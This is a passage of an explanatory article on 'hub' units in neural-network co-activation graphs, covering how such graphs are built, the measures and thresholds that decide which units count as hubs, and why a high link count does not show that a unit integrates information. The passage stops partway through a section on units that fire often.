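# Hub channels in neural networks: units with unusually many co-activation links and how their role is tested

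## Units, links and the claim that hubs integrate information

In a trained neural network, a hub is a component that tends to be active together with unusually many other components. Researchers find hubs by running many inputs through the network, recording each component's activity, and linking any two components whose records match closely enough. A few components usually have far more links than the rest. Having many links does not establish that a component is where the network brings information together. Several papers interpret hubs that way, and they may be right in some cases.

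### Activations and units

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output through several layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. A standard neuron multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight (a number fixed in training), adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron's activation varies with the input, so recording it over ten thousand inputs gives a list of ten thousand numbers. Every measure of co-activation compares such lists.

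"Unit" is a neutral word for any component that yields such a list, and it is needed because "neuron" has no fixed meaning in this literature. In image networks, a convolutional layer applies a small filter at every position of the image, producing a grid of activations called a feature map or channel. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1, uses "neuron" for the entire channel, so it can describe a five-by-five grid of weights between just two "neurons".

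Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long vector for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses "neuron" for one coordinate of that vector. The small model Pythia-160M has 768 of these per layer, and Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" for a unit inside the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token's vector separately. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 of these per layer, or 86,016 in six layers. Removing one per cent of the "neurons" is therefore a different operation in the two papers. The meaning of "channel" also varies, and some work on language models uses it for a coordinate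 of the hidden vector.

Two other common kinds of unit are attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that moves information between tokens by adding to each token a weighted mix of other tokens' content. A sparse-autoencoder feature comes from a second network, which researchers train to reconstruct the first network's activations using a few active elements from a large dictionary. Each element corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed weighted combination of coordinates.

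Researchers go to that trouble because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads have the same problem and that sparse autoencoders only partly solve it. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, its performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. This matters for hubs because describing the same layer by a different set of directions changes the correlations between units, which can change the list of hubs.

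### Circuits and three kinds of connectivity

A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of units and the weights between them, that carries out a recognisable computation. One example from InceptionV1 is a car detector. Its weights from the previous layer favour car windows at the top of the image patch it covers and wheels at the bottom, so researchers can see from these weights which features the unit combines.

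A co-activation graph differs from a graph of the network's weights, and brain research has terms for the difference. Sporns (2007), in *Brain connectivity*, distinguishes anatomical links, statistical dependencies and causal interactions. An anonymous draft, *A Path Already Walked*, applies these distinctions to transformers. Structural connectivity means the weights. Functional connectivity means statistical association between two units' activities, usually a correlation. Effective connectivity means the influence of one unit on another, which researchers measure by patching (overwriting a unit's activation and observing what changes) or approximate with derivatives.

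Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, stress that detecting a functional connection involves no commitment about what caused it. Students of the brain usually have to estimate effective connectivity by fitting a model to recordings. In an artificial network one can simply set a unit to a chosen value and look. (Usage varies here too: *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity* defines the term as structural connectivity plus a model of how each node behaves.)

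A three-unit example shows that two units can have a strong functional link even if neither affects the other. Suppose unit C, in an early layer, has activation 1 when an image contains grass and 0 otherwise. Units A and B are both in the next layer. Each has a positive weight from C and no other input, and no weight joins them. Over a thousand images, three hundred of which show grass, A and B are active on exactly the same three hundred. Their correlation is 1, so their functional link is as strong as possible. Yet if an experimenter holds A at zero, B's activation does not change. If the experimenter holds C at zero, both A and B become inactive.

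The co-activation graph of the three units is a triangle in which every unit has two links, so it does not show that C drives the other two. *Review of EEG, ERP, and Brain Connectivity Estimators as Predictive Biomarkers*, a survey of recordings in social anxiety disorder, lists the same two weaknesses for functional connectivity in brain data. It has no direction, and a third source can produce it.

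Graphs in the language-model literature often consist entirely of links like the one between A and B. Zheng and colleagues correlate coordinates of the hidden vector within a single layer, as do He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, which studies models that take an image and a question together. No weight connects one coordinate to another within the same layer's vector, so any correlation between them must come from earlier layers or the inputs. He and colleagues accordingly caution that their graph is not "a literal wiring diagram".

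The correlations behind these links can carry a lot of information about what a network is doing, even if nothing flows along the links. Zheng and colleagues trained simple predictors called probes to estimate how well a model would predict a given text. For Pythia-160M, a linear probe that received only the correlations between coordinates explained about 86 per cent of the variance, against about 42 per cent for a linear probe on the activations. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the correlation matrix has around 0.6 million entries per layer, which gives its probe far more numbers to work with.

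### Degree, hubs and ablation

Network science studies systems that can be drawn as points joined by links. The points may be airports, web pages or brain regions. A point's degree is its number of links or, if the links have strengths, the sum of those strengths. A hub is a point whose degree is far above the average for its graph.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies a model trained on data from single cells. It traces connections from 4,065 sparse-autoencoder features in one layer to later layers. These edges come from circuit tracing, so they are not co-activation links, but a feature's degree is still the number of edges it has. The average feature had 343 edges and the median feature 284. The best-connected feature had 2,138, about six times the average, and 72 features had more than a thousand.

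The study likens this pattern to a scale-free network, where the number of points with a given degree falls off as a power of that degree. A network can have hubs without being scale-free, although textbooks often introduce the two together, because many skewed degree distributions that include a few very well-connected points are not power laws. Identifying a unit as a hub requires knowing its degree and the degrees of the other units, but not how the network grew.

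*Network Analyses and Nervous System Disorders* (2017) calls the mathematical definition of a hub "a bit nebulous" and notes that most researchers choose the points that score high on some measure of centrality. He and colleagues rank units by degree and take the top one per cent. Zheng and colleagues take the top 50 units in one analysis and the top one per cent in another. Taking a fixed number or percentage of units always produces hubs, even in a graph where all the degrees are nearly equal, so the label alone does not guarantee that a unit has far more links than average.

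Which units are hubs also depends on which kind of connection is counted. *Clique of functional hubs orchestrates population bursts in developmentally regulated neural networks* (2014) describes a computer simulation of spiking nerve cells in which the structural hubs, the cells with the most physical connections, were not the functional hubs, the cells whose firing most reliably preceded that of others. Removing the functional hubs disturbed the bursts of activity that swept the network, while removing cells with few functional links, including the structural hubs, hardly affected the bursts. This result follows directly from the modellers' choice to make the best-connected cells less excitable, so the simulation shows that "hub" is ambiguous without an adjective, but not how common such a split is.

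Removing a unit in this sense is called ablation. The experimenter overwrites the unit's activation with zero, with its average, or with a value recorded on another input, and then measures how the output changes. Zheng and colleagues, for example, hold the chosen coordinates at zero for every token and test the model on exam questions. The choice of replacement matters. If a unit normally sits near 50, the later layers have never received a zero from it, so some of the damage may come from the unusual value itself. Using the average keeps the unit's usual level and removes only its variation between inputs.

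### Three claims about a hub

Someone who writes that a hub integrates information may be making as many as three claims: that the unit has many links, that the network depends on it, and that it combines information from several sources. Each claim needs different evidence, and any one of them can be true while another is false.

The claim about links can be tested from recordings alone, without intervening in the network. It holds up if the unit's degree stays far above the rest when the inputs or the threshold for drawing a link change, and if it exceeds what a suitably randomised comparison would give. Because the test involves no intervention, the result doesn't show whether the network uses the unit. In the toy case, A could acquire a hundred links by sharing its driver with a hundred neighbours and still influence nothing.

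Testing whether a network depends on its hubs requires ablating them and comparing the loss of performance with the loss from removing equally many units of some other kind. The loss from removing hubs has to be larger, because removing almost any large group of units can be expected to reduce performance. Zheng and colleagues and He and colleagues both compare their hubs with randomly chosen units and with the most strongly active ones, which are sensible controls.

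Ablating a unit on its own may have little effect even if the unit contributes to a prediction, because other units can be redundant with it. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that together favour words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, while removing several at once can disrupt the prediction badly. A large effect doesn't necessarily show that a unit integrates information, either. If a unit had the same activation on every input and all the later layers had adjusted to it in training, ablating it could wreck the model, even though a constant activation carries no information about the input and the unit would have nothing to combine.

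To combine information, a unit must receive it from several distinct sources, and its effect on the output must depend on them jointly. Testing this requires varying the sources separately and together. With the car detector, one would present wheels without windows, windows without wheels, and then both, and check whether the response to both is more than the separate responses would predict. One would also hold the unit's activation fixed and check whether the output becomes less sensitive to the pairing. The unit's number of links matters little here, because a unit that responds only to a rare conjunction combines information but is silent on most inputs and may have few links.

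Published papers often make this inference without these steps. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* interprets its edge counts as suggesting that a few features are "computational bottlenecks". *GraphGhost* (2025) traces graphs of tokens through language models and treats nodes with many incoming links as points that integrate information from multiple sources. Across models, the tokens that dominate on this measure include the space, the full stop and "the". Models may gather information at these tokens, but the tokens are also among the most common in English text, which gives them more chances to collect links.

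The inference that hubs integrate information has a precedent in brain research. *A mechanistic model of connector hubs, modularity, and cognition* (2018) proposes that connector hubs, whose links spread over several communities of densely linked points, help to integrate information across those communities. But *Common Connectome Constraints* (2014) links integration specifically to hubs with many incoming connections, and links distribution of information to hubs with many outgoing ones. Because correlation has no direction, a co-activation graph cannot distinguish a unit that collects information from one that distributes it, or either of them from one that only follows the activity of other units.

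He and colleagues are more careful. They found that the same units ranked as hubs across many inputs, but declined to treat that as direct evidence that hubs mediate between image and text. They then zeroed and rescaled the hubs, which tests whether the model depends on them. Testing whether a hub combines information from the image and the question would require changing each independently and following both changes through the hub.

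## How a co-activation graph is built and hubs are picked out

Researchers who look for hubs follow roughly the same steps. They choose units and inputs, record activations, and reduce each recording to one number per observation. They then compute an association for every pair of units, discard the weak associations, add up the rest for each unit, and label the units above a high cutoff as hubs. Each step has more than one reasonable option, so two reasonable procedures can identify different hubs in the same network.

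### Units, inputs and recordings

The choice of units determines which links are possible. *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis* (Horta, Tiddi and colleagues, 2021) takes units from every layer of three image classifiers, including the output classes, so a link can join a channel early in the network to the class "truck". Some links in its graphs therefore connect a unit to one that it feeds. Zheng et al. and He et al. compare coordinates within a single layer, so their graphs cannot contain such links.

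Choosing inputs also means deciding what counts as one observation. Horta and colleagues treat each image as an observation and build one graph from a whole sample of test images. Zheng and colleagues treat each token as an observation and build one graph per text of 256 to 1,024 tokens, for about ten thousand graphs per model. The two designs can produce different links. Suppose two coordinates are both high throughout legal texts and both low throughout recipes, but vary independently from word to word. They would be strongly linked in a graph that pools all the texts but unlinked in graphs of single texts, because the correlation formula subtracts each coordinate's average over that text.

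Short texts also make noisy graphs. The measured correlation between two unrelated units varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n for n independent observations, or about 0.06 for 256 tokens. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real standard deviation is probably larger.

He and colleagues split the tokens of each image-and-question pair by type and build three graphs from the same pass through the model: one over the image tokens, one over the text tokens and one over both. In the joint graph, two coordinates can correlate only because both have higher values on image tokens than on text tokens.

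Many units produce several values per observation, which the researcher has to reduce to one. A convolutional channel has a value at every position of its map, and Horta and colleagues take the mean. In a 14 by 14 map, a channel with a value of 9.8 at one position and 0 at the other 195 has a mean of 0.05, the same as a channel with a value of 0.05 everywhere. Taking the maximum distinguishes the two but relies on a single position. Both methods discard location, so two channels that respond in opposite corners of the image can correlate perfectly. Horta and colleagues acknowledge this loss and suggest giving each region of the map its own node, which would multiply the number of units.

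Attention heads need a similar reduction. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) represents a head by the largest attention weight it places on any token. This weight measures how focused the head is but not which token it focuses on, so two heads that attend to different words in the same sentences look alike.

For sparse-autoencoder features, the links also depend on how much text counts as one observation. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, run a biology textbook through a language model. They count a feature as present in a sentence if its highest activation there exceeds that feature's threshold, and as present in a paragraph or chapter if it is present in any sentence there. Widening the window therefore adds links, since two features that never appear in the same sentence can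 still appear together in every chapter.

### Measures of association

Zheng and colleagues and He and colleagues use the Pearson correlation. If x and y are the recorded values of two units, x̄ and ȳ are their averages, and the sums run over observations, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation lies between −1 and 1. It stays the same under any shift or positive rescaling of either unit's values, so a unit does not gain links just by having large activations. But it depends heavily on extreme observations. If one unit's values are 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 and the other's are 4, 3, 2, 1, 100, the units move in exactly opposite directions over the first four observations, yet the correlation over all five is 0.999.

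Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, replaces each value with its rank among that unit's values and then applies the same formula. In the example, the ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 4, 3, 2, 1, 5, and the rank correlation is 0. Horta and colleagues chose this measure because they did not expect linear relationships between activations. However, it ignores how far a huge response exceeds the next-largest one, which is a drawback if later layers act on the huge responses.

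Sparse-autoencoder features are zero on most inputs, so researchers often record only whether a feature fired. For two features, let n₁₁ be the number of observations in which both fired, n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers in which only the first or only the second did, and n₀₀ the number in which neither did. The raw joint count n₁₁ favours features that fire often. Winnicki and colleagues divide it by the number of observations in which at least one feature fired, which gives the Jaccard index:

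J = n₁₁ / (n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁)

The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation of the two yes-or-no records:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √[(n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)]

Phi and the Jaccard index can rank pairs in opposite orders. Suppose two features each fire in 900 of 1,000 sentences, independently of each other, so that they coincide in 810. Their phi is 0, but their Jaccard index is 810/990, or 0.82. If two rare features each fire in ten of the sentences and share eight, their phi is 0.80 but their Jaccard index is only 0.67. The Jaccard index therefore gives the unrelated pair the stronger link, which is one way to get the false hubs that the next section explains. Winnicki and colleagues reduce the problem by filtering features before they draw links. They compare the biology book with a history and a geology textbook and drop features that are not specific to biology, such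 as those for punctuation and formatting.

Mutual information also covers relationships that are neither linear nor steadily rising:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))]

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. If X is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and Y is X squared, the Pearson correlation is 0, although X determines Y completely. The mutual information is 0.92 bits. Applying the formula to continuous activations requires sorting them into bins or some similar device, and simple estimates come out too high when observations are few. Mutual information is also never negative, so it cannot separate units that fire together from units that take turns.

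All of these measures take two units at a time. A pairwise Ising model, which comes from statistical physics, describes every unit at once. Each unit i has a state sᵢ of +1 or −1, and the model assigns each complete pattern of states a probability:

P(s₁, …, sₙ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

The term hᵢ adjusts how often unit i is on. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly units i and j tend to agree, given the states of all the other units.

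The grass example from the previous section, in which C drives both A and B, shows the difference. In a noisy version, half the images contain grass, and A and B each match C in nine images out of ten, independently of each other. The correlation between A and B is 0.64. In an Ising model of all three units, the coupling between A and B is 0, because once C's state is known, A's state adds no information about B's. If the researcher did not record C, the coupling between A and B becomes 0.76.

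Conditioning on all other units therefore includes only the recorded ones. *Ising models for networks of real neurons* describes how leaving out an unrecorded cell coupled to three recorded ones creates a three-way interaction among them, for which a pairwise model has no term. The pairwise model still fitted the recordings from 40 nerve cells well, which the paper attributes to corrections that stay small when couplings are weak.

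Xu fits such a model to attention heads, adapting a method that *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) applied to sparse-autoencoder features. Xu sets each head to +1 when its attention weight is above its own median over 2,000 examples and to −1 otherwise. Every head is then "on" half the time, so differences in firing rate cannot produce couplings, but a head that focuses sharply on two per cent of inputs is still counted as on for fifty per cent. Xu predicts each head's state from all the others by logistic regression, whose coefficients are twice the couplings, and averages the two estimates for each pair. With 256 heads, the model has 32,640 couplings to estimate. A layer with 5,120 coordinates would have 13 million, which helps explain why plain correlation remains the usual choice for large layers.

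### Negative values and weak links

Correlations and couplings can be negative, so counting a unit's links requires a rule for negative values. If a unit has correlations of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 with four others, adding the signed values gives 0, adding only the positive ones gives 1, and adding absolute values gives 2. Horta and colleagues keep only positive correlations, while He and colleagues add absolute values.

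The better rule depends on the units. A coordinate of a transformer's hidden vector can be negative as easily as positive, and a strong negative correlation links two coordinates as strongly as a positive one. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a negative correlation between two channels means that one tends to be inactive when the other is active. Adding absolute values would then count these channels as co-active even though they are rarely active together.

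Pairs with negative couplings may still belong together. Bhalla and colleagues describe groups of features that each respond to part of the range of a continuous concept such as temperature. These features have negative couplings because they seldom fire at the same time. Features that jointly represent the whole range have positive couplings. A researcher who drops negative values misses the first kind of group entirely.

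The next step is to remove weak links. Horta and colleagues discard every correlation below 0.3, a threshold they chose by trial to keep clearly positive correlations without breaking the graph into separate pieces. For the classifier MobileNetV2, this left 4,012 units and 184,144 of about eight million possible links, or an average degree of 92. Zheng and colleagues and He and colleagues instead keep the strongest links up to a fixed share, which is one per cent in some analyses. At one per cent, the average degree is about 8 in a layer of Pythia-160M and 51 in a layer of Qwen2.5-14B.

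With a fixed threshold, a link requires the same minimum correlation in every network, but some graphs end up far denser than others. *Network Analyses and Nervous System Disorders* cautions that density heavily influences measures such as clustering and path length, and recommends equalising it before comparing graphs. Keeping the same share of links in every graph equalises density, but the correlation cutoff then varies from graph to graph, and in a weakly correlated layer some of the links kept may be little more than noise.

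The correlation threshold for counting a link can reverse how two units rank. Suppose one unit has forty correlations of 0.28, another has five of 0.35, and neither has any others above 0.2. At a threshold of 0.25, the first unit has forty links and the second has five. At 0.3, the first has none and the second still has five. Horta and colleagues list this dependence on the threshold among the limits of their method.

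Zheng and colleagues and He and colleagues both tested how removing links affects prediction. He and colleagues found that their probes were about as accurate with one per cent of links as with twenty. Zheng and colleagues found that their probes lost little accuracy when 90 per cent of links were removed, but clearly lost accuracy when only one per cent were kept. These results support using sparse graphs for prediction, but they don't show whether the hubs stay the same. A probe uses thousands of links, so it can work well even if individual units change rank.

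Winnicki and colleagues use a third rule, which links each feature to its strongest neighbours in an undirected graph. If the rule takes ten neighbours per feature, every feature has at least ten links, and any extra links come from other features that have it among their ten. A high degree then reflects how many features have a given one among their strongest neighbours, so this rule can pick out different units than a global threshold would.

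### Degree and the hub cutoff

The degree of unit i is k = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The weighted version, s = Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ|, is often called strength, although He and colleagues call it degree. Many weak links can add up to the same strength as a few strong ones. In the full graph of the example above, the forty correlations of 0.28 contribute 11.2 to the strength and the five of 0.35 contribute 1.75.

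When there is one graph per input, the researcher must also combine them. Zheng et al. average the graphs, rank the units in the averaged graph, and then check how often the same units rank as hubs in individual graphs. He et al. select hubs separately for each input and compute the share of inputs on which a unit qualifies. A unit that is highly connected on a few inputs and ordinary on the rest could rank high in the averaged graph but rarely qualify as a hub on individual inputs.

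The last step is to choose a cutoff for counting a unit as a hub, and the choice is mostly convention. A layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B has 896 coordinates, so the top one per cent is nine units. Zheng and colleagues use the top 50, nearly six per cent of the layer, in their analysis of recurring hubs.

Horta and colleagues also rank units by PageRank, in which a link from a high-scoring neighbour counts for more:

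PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ PR(j)/D(j)

N is the number of units, A the link weight, D the weighted degree and d a damping factor between 0 and 1. They point out that a unit with low degree may still have a high PageRank. But in a connected, undirected graph, setting d to 1 makes the scores proportional to degree, so any difference between the two rankings there comes from the damping.

### Bridges, communities and rich clubs

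Degree does not reveal where a unit's links go. Betweenness is one attempt to measure that. It adds up, over all pairs of other units, the share of shortest paths between them that pass through the unit:

b(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t and σₛₜ(v) the number of those that run through v.

The unit with the lowest degree in a graph can have the highest betweenness. For example, a graph might have two groups of four units, with every possible link inside each group and none between them, plus an extra unit linked to one member of each group. The extra unit has degree 2, the two members it links to have degree 4, and the other six have degree 3. But all 16 pairs with one unit in each group (four times four) are connected only through the extra unit, so its betweenness is 16. The two members it links to have a betweenness of 15 each, and the other six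 have 0.

This example fits roads or cables better than correlations, because correlations constrain one another. If a unit correlates at 0.9 with each of two others, those two must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. At a threshold of 0.3 they would be linked directly, and the first unit would no longer bridge them. A unit can be this kind of bridge only if its links are fairly weak. No signal travels along the links within a single layer, so high betweenness there is weak evidence that a unit relays anything.

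The participation coefficient looks for bridging units through communities, so the researcher first has to divide the graph into them. Guimerà and Amaral, in *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks*, search for the division with the highest modularity,

M = Σₛ [lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)²]

where L is the total number of links, lₛ the number inside community s and dₛ the summed degree of its members. The first term is the share of links that fall inside the community and the second is the share to expect by chance. If a unit has k links in total and kₛ of them lead to community s, its participation coefficient is

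P = 1 − Σₛ (kₛ/k)²

A unit whose six links all go to one community has P = 1 − (6/6)² = 0. If the six links are split evenly among three communities, P = 1 − 3 × (2/6)² = 2/3. P depends on the share of links that goes to each community, not on the total number, so a unit with just two links, one to each of two communities, has P = 1/2.

Guimerà and Amaral combine the participation coefficient P with a within-community z-score, z = (κ − κ̄)/σ, where κ is the number of links a unit has inside its own community, and κ̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that number over the community's members. Units with z of at least 2.5 are hubs. A hub with P up to 0.30 is provincial, one with P between 0.30 and 0.75 is a connector, and one with P above 0.75 is "kinless", with links spread almost evenly over the whole graph. Hubs need not have the highest total degree. A unit with five links to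 each of ten communities, including its own, has fifty links, but if the members of its own community average ten internal links each, its z is negative, so it is not a hub.

Their study of metabolic networks in twelve organisms suggests that the distinction matters. Metabolites that had few links but connected several communities were conserved across species more reliably than provincial hubs were. One such metabolite, N-carbamoyl-L-aspartate, takes part in only three reactions but joins two major parts of metabolism.

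The cutoffs do not automatically carry over to other networks. *Reduced integration and improved segregation of functional brain networks in Alzheimer's disease* (2018) sets the hub threshold at z above 1.5 for a network of 68 brain regions. If internal degrees followed a bell curve, a cutoff of 2.5 would admit about 0.6 per cent of units and a cutoff of 1.5 about 7 per cent. *A New Measure of Centrality for Brain Networks* argues that degrees in brain networks do not follow a bell curve, so the share of units above a given z varies between networks. In a community of seven units, no unit can reach a z of 2.5, whatever its links. With m communities, P cannot exceed 1 − 1/m, so a unit can be kinless only if there are at least five communities. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) mentions versions of P that accommodate negative links and others that correct for known biases.

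Any uncertainty in the communities also carries over to P. Horta and colleagues divided the MobileNetV2 graph with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method with a resolution setting. At the default of 1.0 they found three communities: one with deer, dog and horse, another with frog, bird and cat, and a third with the vehicles. At 1.2 the two animal communities merged. They report a modularity of 0.489 for both divisions, so modularity gives no reason to prefer either. A unit with its links split equally between the two animal communities has P = 1/2 in the first division and P = 0 in the second. If it is a hub in both, changing the resolution turns it from a connector hub into a provincial hub.

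The rich-club coefficient describes the hubs as a set and asks for the density of links among them. If N units have a degree above k, and E links join those units to one another, then

φ(k) = 2E / [N(N − 1)]

In the nine-unit example, the two units with degree above 3 are not linked to each other, so φ(3) = 0. Units with many links tend to be linked to one another by chance. *A Path Already Walked* therefore divides φ(k) by its average in randomised graphs that preserve each unit's degree. Only a ratio above 1 suggests a rich club.

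### The graph contract

With this many choices, a claim that a network has hubs is hard to assess unless it states which choices were made. *A Path Already Walked* proposes that every graph claim about a transformer come with a "graph contract" of five parts: which components are the nodes, how measured effects become links, which prompts define the graph, which null model serves for comparison, and which behaviour the graph should predict. The paper is an anonymous submission and reports no experiments to support the proposal. Its reasoning is still sound, because changing a threshold or a resolution setting can change the results considerably.

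The contract also has rules for particular steps. Researchers should state how they convert signed values or else build separate positive and negative graphs. They should not quietly turn a directed graph into an undirected one. Thresholds or densities should match across the models under comparison, and a path-based measure needs a convention for pairs that no path connects. The null model should preserve the architecture, the density, the degrees and the order of the layers. (Preserving degrees suits a test of rich clubs or communities. It cannot test whether the degrees themselves are unusual, since every randomised graph would have the same ones.)

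As a first application, the paper suggests building a graph with attention heads as nodes and patching effects as links, and fixing its density before computing any statistic. The claim fails if the statistic is no higher than in the null graphs, or if it predicts held-out patching results no better than a simple count of components.

Much of the contract is easy to fill in for existing work on hubs. In the ablation experiments of Zheng and colleagues, the nodes are coordinates in a middle layer, the links are Pearson correlations over tokens, and the behaviour is accuracy on exam questions. The null model is harder to fill in, because the randomly chosen units in those experiments control only for the ablation. A null model for degree would require randomising the recordings, rebuilding the graph and checking how large a hub still appears.

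## How a high link count can arise without integration

A unit can have many co-activation links without receiving any input from the units it is linked to. It may follow a signal that many other units also follow, fire so often that it overlaps with nearly every other unit, or activate extremely strongly on the same single token as dozens of others. The rule for drawing links and the choice of coordinates can also give some units more links. Most of these causes have a remedy, but several of the remedies also remove links that a researcher would want to keep.

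### A shared signal

Suppose every unit i follows a common signal g to some extent:

xᵢ = aᵢg + √(1 − aᵢ²) eᵢ

Here g and the noise terms eᵢ are independent of one another, with mean 0 and variance 1, and aᵢ is a number between 0 and 1. Each xᵢ then has variance 1, so the correlation of two units is the average of the product xᵢxⱼ. Multiplying out gives four terms. Three of them contain a product of independent quantities and average to zero. The fourth, aᵢaⱼg², averages to aᵢaⱼ, so

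corr(xᵢ, xⱼ) = aᵢaⱼ

For example, if one of ten units (the follower) has a = 0.9 and the other nine have a = 0.5, the follower correlates at 0.45 with each of the others, and they correlate at 0.25 with one another. At a cutoff of 0.4, the follower has nine links and the others have one each, though no unit affects any other. The signal g could be anything that varies over the inputs, such as whether a token belongs to the image or the text in the joint graphs of He and colleagues.

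Simulations with known wiring show that co-activation links can differ greatly from direct connections. *Perspective* (Hütt, Kaiser and Hilgetag, 2014), a review of activity patterns in brain networks, describes a deterministic model on sparse random networks in which directly connected nodes were less likely to be active together than nodes without a direct connection.

Adding up correlations instead of counting links doesn't avoid the problem. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to correlation networks*, show that for units with variance 1, the sum of a unit's signed correlations equals its covariance with the total activity of all units:

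Σⱼ corr(xᵢ, xⱼ) = cov(xᵢ, Σⱼ xⱼ)

High signed strength means that a unit's activity resembles the summed activity of the layer. The unit may be adding up input from the other units, or the same signal may be driving all of them.

A unit that combines sources can have fewer links than the follower. Suppose nine units are independent, and a tenth (the combiner) is 0.3 times their sum plus a little noise. The nine sources account for 81 per cent of the combiner's variance, but each correlates with it at only 0.3, so the combiner has no links at a cutoff of 0.4.

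Partial correlation is the usual remedy. It predicts each of two units from all the other recorded units, subtracts the predictions, and correlates what is left. If the researcher also recorded g, the partial correlations among the ten units of the first example are zero. If g was not recorded, the follower has a partial correlation of 0.21 with each of the other nine units, and those nine have partial correlations of 0.04 with one another. A cutoff of 0.4 then removes the false hub, but keeping the nine strongest links brings it back. The combiner's links stay above that cutoff, with a partial correlation of 0.57 with each source. However, its independent sources have partial correlations of −0.32 with one another, because when their total is fixed, a higher value in one source means a lower total for the rest.

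As Masuda and colleagues explain, partial correlation also requires at least as many observations as units and has a larger sampling error than plain correlation. A text of 256 tokens is therefore too short for the 768 coordinates of a layer in Pythia-160M. With 1,024 independent tokens, the standard error is about 0.06, twice that of plain correlation. No single text in the study by Zheng and colleagues is long enough for the 5,120 coordinates of Qwen2.5-14B.

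Another remedy is to remove the shared signal. A correlation matrix can be split into modes, which are patterns of joint variation, and the largest mode often reflects a trend common to all units. Subtracting it lowers the follower's matrix entry with each of the others from 0.45 to −0.04, which removes the false hub. But it also lowers the combiner's entry with each source from 0.30 to −0.02, so this remedy can delete a real combination as well. Masuda and colleagues interpret the largest mode as a common trend only if all units enter it with the same sign, but that condition holds in both examples and so doesn't distinguish them.

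### Correlations that imply other correlations

Correlations are partly transitive, as the bridge example in the previous section showed. The general rule for three units i, j and k is

ρᵢⱼ ≥ ρᵢₖρⱼₖ − √[(1 − ρᵢₖ²)(1 − ρⱼₖ²)]

This lets a single relationship produce many links. Imagine fifty units that are near-copies of one another, with mutual correlations of 0.95, and another unit that correlates at 0.6 with one of them. By the formula, it must correlate at 0.32 or more with each of the other 49. At a cutoff of 0.3 it has fifty links, although the group offers it little more than one source of information. (In brain graphs, membership of a large community can raise a region's degree in a similar way.)

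Partial correlation overcorrects when many units are near-copies of one another. If fifty units share one signal, each with its own noise, and another unit correlates equally with all of them, its partial correlation with each is about 0.004. The other 49 copies already predict nearly everything the pair has in common, so a real relationship with the group disappears from the graph. Merging near-copies into one unit before counting links would avoid both this error and the inflated link count that plain correlation produces.

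Transitivity also limits how varied a hub's neighbours can be. If a unit is correlated with several units that are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of those correlations cannot add up to more than 1, because together the units cannot explain more than all of its variance. At a correlation cutoff of c, a unit can therefore have at most 1/c² mutually uncorrelated neighbours, which is six at 0.4 and eleven at 0.3. The average unit had 92 links in the MobileNetV2 graph of Horta and colleagues, which used a cutoff of 0.3 and rank correlations, which obey the same limit. Even an average unit in that graph must have many neighbours that carry overlapping information, so a link count is a poor estimate of the number of distinct sources.

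Raising the cutoff does not reliably separate direct relationships from indirect ones. Masuda and colleagues give the example of two direct correlations of 0.7 and 0.6 that create an indirect one of 0.4. A cutoff of 0.5 removes only the indirect link. If the direct correlations are 0.3 and 0.4, the same cutoff removes the direct links too. The researchers add that thresholding inflates the number of triangles in a graph, even if the recordings are random and independent.

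### Units that fire often

Raw counts of joint activations, which Hütt and colleagues use for their simulated nodes, tend to be higher for units that fire often. If two independent units are on in shares p and q of n observations, they are on together about npq times.

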